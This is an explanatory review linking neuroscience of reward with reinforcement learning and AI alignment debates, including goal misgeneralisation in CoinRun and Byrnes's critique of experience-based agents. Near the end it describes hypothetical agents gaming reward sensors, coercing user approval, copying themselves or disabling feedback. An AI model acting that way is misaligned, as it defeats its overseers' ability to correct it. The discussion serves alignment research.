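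A single region of the human brain seems to track the value of very different goods. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a review about eating, describes a meta-analysis of brain scans in which several areas responded to the value of rewards such as food and money, but only the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did so for each type of reward taken separately. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reports that this region and the striatum also appear to track the value of smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes. When people traded money for the chance to look at attractive faces, activity in the back part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the exchange rate between the two.

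Neuroscientists call this the common-currency hypothesis, and it has critics. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that overlapping activity is consistent with a shared code but doesn't prove one. Two studies provided stronger evidence by using activity patterns in the region to predict preferences across categories. But both used only rewards, and bigger rewards also attract more attention, so the patterns might reflect how much an item stands out rather than its value. *A Common Neural Account for Social and Nonsocial Decisions* found that social choices engaged the back of the medial prefrontal cortex and non-social ones the front. *Upward and downward comparisons across monetary and status domains*, a meta-analysis of how people compare themselves with others, found that some regions responded more to money and others more to status.

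Even if the hypothesis is right, a common scale only lets a brain compare a meal with a banknote. Two people can use the same scale, in the same brain region, and rank the meal and the banknote in opposite orders.

### A lever that rats learned to hate

The same animal can also reverse what it wants. Hunger makes food more pleasant, cold makes warmth more pleasant, and a shortage of sodium makes seawater taste good, as *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a reward function. The body has set points for quantities such as glucose and temperature, and an animal's drive is its distance from them:

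drive = (|set point₁ − level₁|ⁿ + |set point₂ − level₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = drive before the outcome − drive after it

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the shortage. One unit of salt is then worth 9 − 4 = 5 to an animal three units short, 1 − 0 = 1 to an animal one unit short, and 0 − 1 = −1, a punishment, to an animal that has enough. The value also depends on other needs, so it falls to about 2.9 for the first animal if it is also three units short of water.

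An ordinary learning algorithm can then use this reward. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, if the animal discounts the future, maximising total reward is the same as minimising its total discounted distance from the set points. Two animals could therefore have the same learning algorithm and the same formula for drive but want different things, because their set points differ or because one has just eaten.

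Sodium depletion changes how rats' dopamine neurons respond to salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a salty solution pushed the neurons' activity below its resting level in rats with enough sodium. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than the researchers had earlier seen for sugar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models such effects by adding a drive function to a standard learning agent.

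An animal judges a taste while tasting it, so these recordings don't show whether need also changes the value of something the animal has learned. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with 12 rats. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, with its own sound, a tube delivered a 9% salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution is about three times as salty as seawater, and normal rats gape in disgust at it. A second lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

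After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it within seconds, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Over 80% of them licked their paws or stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they taste something pleasant. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change.

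Until then, the rats had only ever found the salt disgusting. When the researchers later delivered the solution again, the rats responded to it as pleasant, but this didn't make the lever any more attractive. Some days later, once the rats' sodium had recovered, the lever lost much of its attraction, although they hadn't tasted the 9% solution again.

Robinson and Berridge argue that this contradicts the idea that a cue's pull comes from its stored value. Under the basic temporal-difference rule, the salt lever has a negative value, which can rise only after the rat experiences the lever followed by pleasant salt. In their model, the brain adds a term for the body's current state to the learned value. If the learned value is −2 and the state adds 5, the lever's value becomes 3. The added term has to be specific to salt, since the sugar lever gained nothing.

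The experiment is a problem for the simplest learning rule. It is less of a problem for a model-based learner, which calculates values at the moment of choice but still needs some way to know that salt has become good. In earlier experiments, rats that had to perform a learned action to get salt often failed to work this out until they had tasted it in the new state. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue accounts for the different results.

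In a separate group of rats, a protein that marks recently active cells increased in the ventral tegmental area and the nucleus accumbens when sodium-depleted animals saw the salt lever. This suggests that the reward circuit took part, but it doesn't show that dopamine neurons signalled the change. The rats in the behavioural test went from avoiding the lever to seeking it overnight, with no change in their training.

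### What behaviour reveals about reward

A system's behaviour might reveal what it values even if its learning signals don't. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its choices. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that this is difficult because any given policy is optimal under many reward functions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates their theorem as a set of linear constraints that the rewards must satisfy.

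*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) works out these constraints for a small grid of white and shaded cells. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's policy is optimal exactly when:

- **white cells:** w₀ ≤ 0
- **shaded cells:** w₁ ≤ 2.539 × w₀

Here w₀ and w₁ are the rewards for entering each kind of cell. If the reward for a white cell is −1, the reward for a shaded cell can be −2.539 or anything lower. An agent that loses 3 in a shaded cell and one that loses 100 therefore choose the same route from every starting point. Rewards of zero for both kinds of cell also fit, because every route is then equally good.

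In another grid, the two agents could take different routes. Suppose they can reach the exit through one shaded cell or through ten white ones. The penalties on the white route add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, about 6.5 in total. The first agent goes through the shaded cell, and the second takes the white route.

More data from the same grid wouldn't help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit even infinite data equally well. Assuming that the agent makes mistakes doesn't help either. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that the problem remains under all three standard models of behaviour, two of which allow for some randomness.

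For one of those models, in which agents gain a little from keeping their choices varied, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that fits a policy:

reward = log(probability of the action) + ν(now) − γ × expected ν(next)

The function ν gives the value of each situation, and an observer can choose it freely. Whatever values the observer attributes to the agent, some reward function makes them correct and leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

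Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that, in this same model, an observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching the agent pursue the same reward with two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough.

This still assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward function into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner that turns it into behaviour. Someone who eats cake every day might like cake and plan well, or might hate cake and have a planner that always picks the option they value least. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment, so varying the conditions can't show which is right.

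Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't single out the sensible pair either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reversed pair is about as simple, and that other absurd pairs are simpler still, such as one in which the person wants nothing and the planner just lists their actions. How simple a description is depends on the language it's written in, so this part of the argument holds only for languages they consider reasonable. They conclude that an observer has to assume something about the planner or the reward that they can't learn from behaviour.

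Brain recordings can provide some evidence of what a person values. Bursts of dopamine can reinforce the action just before them, so a burst at the sight of cake would count against the idea that the person hates cake. This evidence is imperfect because dopamine neurons also respond to new flavours and other surprises. The match between the learning rules of artificial agents and the brain helps researchers know which signal to look for, but they still have to record which events trigger it.

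### The coin and the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that engineers can write an agent's reward function and still not know what the agent pursues. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

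When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. It had learned to go right, which had always earned the same reward as reaching the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

The agent was an actor-critic system, so the researchers could examine its learned values separately from its policy. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, with no discernible difference when the coin was absent. To test whether the actor and critic agreed, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. Training on one reward function had given the actor and critic different goals, neither of which was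 to reach the coin.

Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) later explained when the problem arises, using the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose the best possible score in each maze is 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score, it can end with a mouse that goes to the corner wherever the cheese is.

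They propose training on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, a shortfall they call regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese does worst in the mazes that reveal this flaw, so those mazes become common in training. They proved that an agent with nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret can't have this problem in any mix of the available mazes. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than standard training but still failed sometimes. The proof assumes that the rare mazes are available for training and that the reward in them is correct.

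Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked what agents pursue after training on one goal and then another. They used the same algorithm to train 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained 96 of them on a second goal. They offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, including colours and shapes it had never seen.

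Each agent's choices were surprisingly consistent. The researchers gave every object a score for each agent, and for about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. But in one of Langosco's mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so neither preference holds for all agents.

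Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage of training, even when they were irrelevant to the second goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the new feature that came with it. This resembles the blocking that Kamin found in rats. Two agents with the same learning algorithm and final reward function could therefore end up with different preferences if their earlier training differed.

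### Would a shared world bring values together?

Someone who expects values to converge can accept all of this and argue that the CoinRun agent went wrong because its training levels varied too little. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. On this view, agents that operate in our world and get their reward from people may come to value what people value.

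The evidence supports the first half of this argument, that varied experience brings an agent's goal closer to its reward function. But varied experience brought the CoinRun agent back to the coin because its reward function rewarded coins. More experience of the same world would make the shock agent, unlike the food agent, better at finding shocks.

Agents in a shared world will also learn to value many of the same means, even if their goals differ. For example, agents that want different things from a locked room all learn to value the key, so this shared value is little evidence of what each would do once inside. Langosco's group also trained an agent with a reward only for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, pursuing keys for their own sake even though it could use only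 half of them.

A shared source of reward is a stronger argument for shared values, because a reward based on people's approval depends on human values. But it rewards what people approve of when they judge the agent's behaviour, which can differ from what they would want if they knew everything about that behaviour. If the two rarely differ in training, an agent can learn to pursue either one, just as the mouse can learn to seek the corner or the cheese.

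To show that an agent and a person share values, researchers would need to compare their reward functions, including which events count as reward, how much each is worth relative to the others, and how this changes with need. They would also need to test both in situations where the usual means no longer achieve the end. The matches between brains and algorithms provide neither kind of evidence.

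Some of these comparisons are already possible. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* describes artificial agents whose reward depends on simulated bodily needs. Researchers could give such an agent the salt test by teaching it to avoid a cue for some nutrient, depriving it of that nutrient for the first time, and seeing whether it approaches the cue at once.

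## What the learning system does shape: risk, patience and the formation of goals

Two agents that want the same food can still behave differently if one avoids gambles or won't wait. Attitudes to risk and delay depend on the learning system as well as the reward function, so a match in how brains and algorithms learn is somewhat relevant to them. It may also be relevant to how goals form, which AI researchers dispute.

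### Risk

The distributional learner's three channels settled at 2, 5 and 8 for a slot machine that pays 0 or 10 at even odds. For a machine that always pays 5, all three settle at 5. If the part of the system that chooses actions averages all the channels, it values both machines at 5 and has no preference. If it averages only the two lower channels, it values the gamble at 3.5 and takes the sure 5. If it averages only the two upper channels, it values the gamble at 6.5 and takes the gamble.

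The same distributional code can therefore support caution or boldness, depending on how the rest of the system uses it. If the brain has such a code, the code alone would not determine an animal's attitude to risk.

A bias can also arise while the predictions are forming. If every channel's share of positive weight rises by 0.1, the channels settle at 3, 6 and 9. Their average is 6, so even a system that counts all of them equally prefers the gamble to a sure 5.

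Romero Pinto and Uchida (2023), in *Tonic dopamine and biases in value learning*, looked for a bias of this kind in mice. They reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had damaged the habenula, a brain region that can suppress dopamine neurons, in five mice and compared them with seven controls. Odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. The mice with habenula damage licked more than the controls in anticipation of uncertain water, and the difference grew over several sessions, which suggests that the extra licking was learned. Their dopamine response to the 50% odour was closer to their response to the 90% odour than to the 10% odour, while in the controls it was about halfway between the two.

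The dopamine neurons had a higher resting firing rate in the damaged mice. Their positive shares, measured from their responses to outcomes, had the same average in both groups, so a rise in the neurons' average optimism does not appear to explain the result.

Romero Pinto and Uchida propose that a higher baseline level of dopamine changes how the receiving cells learn. D2 receptors bind dopamine much more readily than D1 receptors. In the simplest model, the share of receptors that dopamine occupies is c/(c + K), where c is the dopamine concentration and K is the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied. They put K at about 10 nanomolar for D2 and 1,000 for D1, and the normal baseline at 50 to 100. If the baseline doubles from 50 to 100, the effect of a small further change in dopamine falls by about 70% at D2 receptors but only 9% at D1 receptors. D2 cells, which learn from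 the pauses in dopamine that follow bad surprises, therefore learn much less from each pause, and good surprises have relatively more influence on learning.

This proposal fits the data, but the study is a preprint, it estimated dopamine levels in the striatum by simulation, and researchers dispute whether the two receptors differ so much. If the proposal is right, an animal's optimism depends partly on cells that the recordings of dopamine neurons don't cover.

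Studies of people give similar results. Romero Pinto and Uchida cite a 2009 brain-scan study in which people with a greater capacity to make dopamine learned better from gains, but not from losses. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost dopamine neurons, learn better from bad outcomes than from good ones. Some studies find that people with major depression learn less from rewards, and others find that mood follows recent prediction errors more closely than it follows how good the outcomes are.

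Learning more from losses than from gains also seems to go with avoiding risk. Shabel, Murphy and Malinow (2014), in *Negative learning bias is associated with risk aversion*, studied rats bred as a model of depression. These rats were slower than ordinary rats to switch to an option whose reward had grown, faster to abandon one whose reward had shrunk, and more likely to choose a constant reward over a variable one. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* (2024), Niv and colleagues found a similar link in people in 2012.

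Most of this evidence is correlational, and it often relies on learning rates estimated from choices, which Louie's simulations showed can be misleading. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (2025) also notes that in some models, learning from punishment depends on serotonin, another chemical messenger. *Habenula–ventral tegmental area functional coupling and risk aversion in humans* (2025) does cite causal evidence, from experiments in which activating dopamine neurons with light influenced risky decisions, but those results don't show whether the cause was a biased code or a biased reading of it.

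### Patience

The same reasoning applies to delay. Suppose a system has two sets of channels, one with a discount factor of 0.9 per second and the other with 0.5, and has to choose between a reward of 1 and a later reward of 2. The table gives the value of each reward.

| Channels read | 1 now | 2 after three seconds | 1 after four seconds | 2 after seven seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 only | 1 | 1.46 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
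| γ = 0.5 only | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Average of both | 1 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

A system that uses only the first set always waits for the larger reward, and one that uses only the second never does. A system that averages them takes a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 in three seconds, but waits for the larger reward if both are delayed by four more seconds. People who plan to save next month and then spend the money when the month arrives show a similar reversal. No single discount factor can produce this reversal, because delaying both rewards equally multiplies both values by the same amount.

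So an animal could be inconsistent about time even if each of its dopamine neurons discounts at a constant rate, as Masset's recordings suggest. But the mice in that study didn't choose between sooner and later rewards, and the recordings can't show how the rest of the brain combines the neurons' signals.

Discounting also affects what a learner comes to want. A cue that comes ten seconds before a reward of 1 gains a value of about 0.35 if the discount factor γ is 0.9 per second, and about 0.001 if it is 0.5. The less patient learner will hardly pursue that cue, though both learners have the same reward function.

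### Does reward become the goal?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that training by reward doesn't by default produce an agent that wants reward. In the update rule, reward only determines how strongly training reinforces the agent's last action, whatever led to it. In CoinRun, the same reward could strengthen a tendency to seek the coin or a tendency to go right.

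The match with dopamine supports the idea that reward strengthens the behavior that precedes it, since mice repeated a choice when researchers activated their dopamine neurons just after they made it. The match doesn't show which of several possible motives the dopamine strengthened.

Human behavior is some evidence for Turner's view, because people don't simply pursue whatever their reward circuits respond to. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of avoiding an addictive drug in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). The drug would score highly on the person's reward function, but the person avoids it because of their learned values. Some people with an alcohol problem take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward function.

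Turner's argument concerns what happens by default, so an agent that can represent its reward could still come to pursue it. Wang's meta-learning networks, for example, received each reward as an input. In the comments on Byrnes's post, a reader asked whether training teaches an agent explicitly what reward looks like or only gives it a collection of pulls and aversions. Byrnes answered that it depends on the setup, but that his warnings hold in both cases.

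### The drives behind the rewards

Byrnes thinks researchers have to study the brain's reward function to understand where human goals come from. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) summarises his division of the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and parts of the striatum, makes up about 96% of the brain by his rough estimate and acquires its knowledge within a lifetime. The steering subsystem, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, comes largely from the genome and supplies the rewards. Byrnes considers the adult learning subsystem too complex to understand directly. He wants researchers to work out the innate drives behind human kindness and cooperation, edit them, and build them into future AI.

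Most of the matches between brains and algorithms concern what Byrnes calls the learning subsystem. They make his plan somewhat more plausible, because a machine that learns as the brain does might turn a human-like reward function into human-like goals. But they don't show what that function is, which is the part he says we need.

Byrnes offers anatomy and everyday cases as evidence. When a reader asked why a captured revolutionary would die under torture to keep a secret, Byrnes replied that pain pushes the captive to talk while a drive to be liked or admired pushes the other way. This explanation is hard to test, because a strong enough drive for admiration could account for almost any sacrifice. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody knows how the social part of the human reward function works. He suspects it responds to what the brain is thinking and planning as well as to what happens.

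### Recovering the brain's reward function

Mineault and colleagues propose finding the brain's reward function from data, then giving AI systems the parts worth copying and leaving out drives such as aggression. One of their methods relies directly on the match with dopamine. If dopamine neurons signal the error d, rearranging the temporal-difference equation gives the reward:

r = d + V(now) − γ·V(next)

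This requires knowing the values as well as the errors. In the earlier light-and-juice example, a trained monkey has errors of 0.81 at the light, 0 at the juice and −1 if the juice doesn't come. A monkey for which the light itself was worth 0.81, the expected juice nothing and its absence −1 would have the same errors. Recordings from the first trials could distinguish the two monkeys, because the first would respond only to the juice and the second only to the light. Brain recordings made during learning can therefore reveal something about reward that a trained animal's behaviour can't.

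In practice, the method has to deal with differences among dopamine neurons and a reward function that changes with bodily needs and age. Some rewards also depend on learning. A young songbird memorises its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons then fire in bursts when it sings closer to that song than expected. The memorised song thus becomes a source of reward, which blurs Byrnes's division between innate drives and learned knowledge.

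Mineault and colleagues also consider inferring the brain's objectives from networks that predict its activity, as Cross's group did with games, but they acknowledge obstacles. Vision scores on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well networks predict brain recordings, had barely moved in six years. In one study, networks trained to predict the next word and networks trained to translate German into English predicted the brain activity of English speakers listening to podcasts equally well, so this kind of match can't distinguish even objectives that different.

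### Agents that learn from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want future agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions over months or years. Rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate, sleep and exam results, and a neural network would choose and combine these signals to suit the user's goal. The user's feedback would keep adjusting the network, so if an agent told to make paperclips began to cause concern, the reward would change before the agent did serious damage. They add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

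Their main evidence is about ability. The program AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal mathematical proofs, generated a hundred million more by trial and error, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The match with the brain is also evidence about ability, since it suggests that animals learn from a continuous stream of experience in a related way. Animals also have adjustable rewards, as the salt experiment with rats showed. But evolution fixed how a rat's rewards adjust, and in this proposal a person's feedback would have to guide the adjustment.

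Byrnes replied that the plan would produce agents indifferent to human welfare. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for its user's approval could force the user to give it. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he stresses that engineers write reward functions in code, so such an agent can't rely on the ordinary meaning of the words that describe its reward. He thinks adjusting the mixture of signals wouldn't help if every mixture leads to dangerous behaviour.

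Byrnes's most persuasive point concerns timing. An agent chooses its plans by learned value, and the reward corrects that value only after the agent has acted. For a plan such as copying itself to another computer or disabling the feedback, the correction could come too late. His claim that every mixture of signals is dangerous is less secure, because he supports it with examples and general argument rather than proof. Rewards that cover only short periods would reduce the danger, but he thinks they would also remove the agent's ability to plan far ahead. He says he has no solution.

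Both sides have since held to their views. *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post, reports that Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a first funding round of about one billion dollars. In February 2026, Byrnes repeated his prediction in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), where he also anticipates the objection that people and today's language models don't behave this way.

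### How far language models fit

Language models are only partly comparable to game-playing agents, because they learn to predict text before any training by reward. Their reward training also differs. Silver and Sutton note that training on people's ratings of a model's answers often bypassed learned value functions, although some versions do train a critic.

DeepSeek's GRPO has no critic and scores each answer as a whole, which makes it closer to Rescorla and Wagner's rule than to the step-by-step prediction errors that match dopamine activity.

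Byrnes thinks that text prediction explains why current models seem kind. It directly trains a model to write what a person wrote next. People copy others less automatically, and are more likely to imitate someone they admire than someone they despise. He therefore doesn't expect the kindness to carry over to agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reward. The 2026 discussion *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* describes the reward training that follows text prediction as a "thin layer". A reader of his February essay objected that the share of reinforcement learning in language models keeps growing, and that models built on human imitation might keep human-like goals as they become more capable.

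Researchers could investigate part of this disagreement by giving copies of one text-trained model different amounts of reward training, then testing each copy in situations where the reward and the intended goal differ, as they did when Langosco's group moved the coin.
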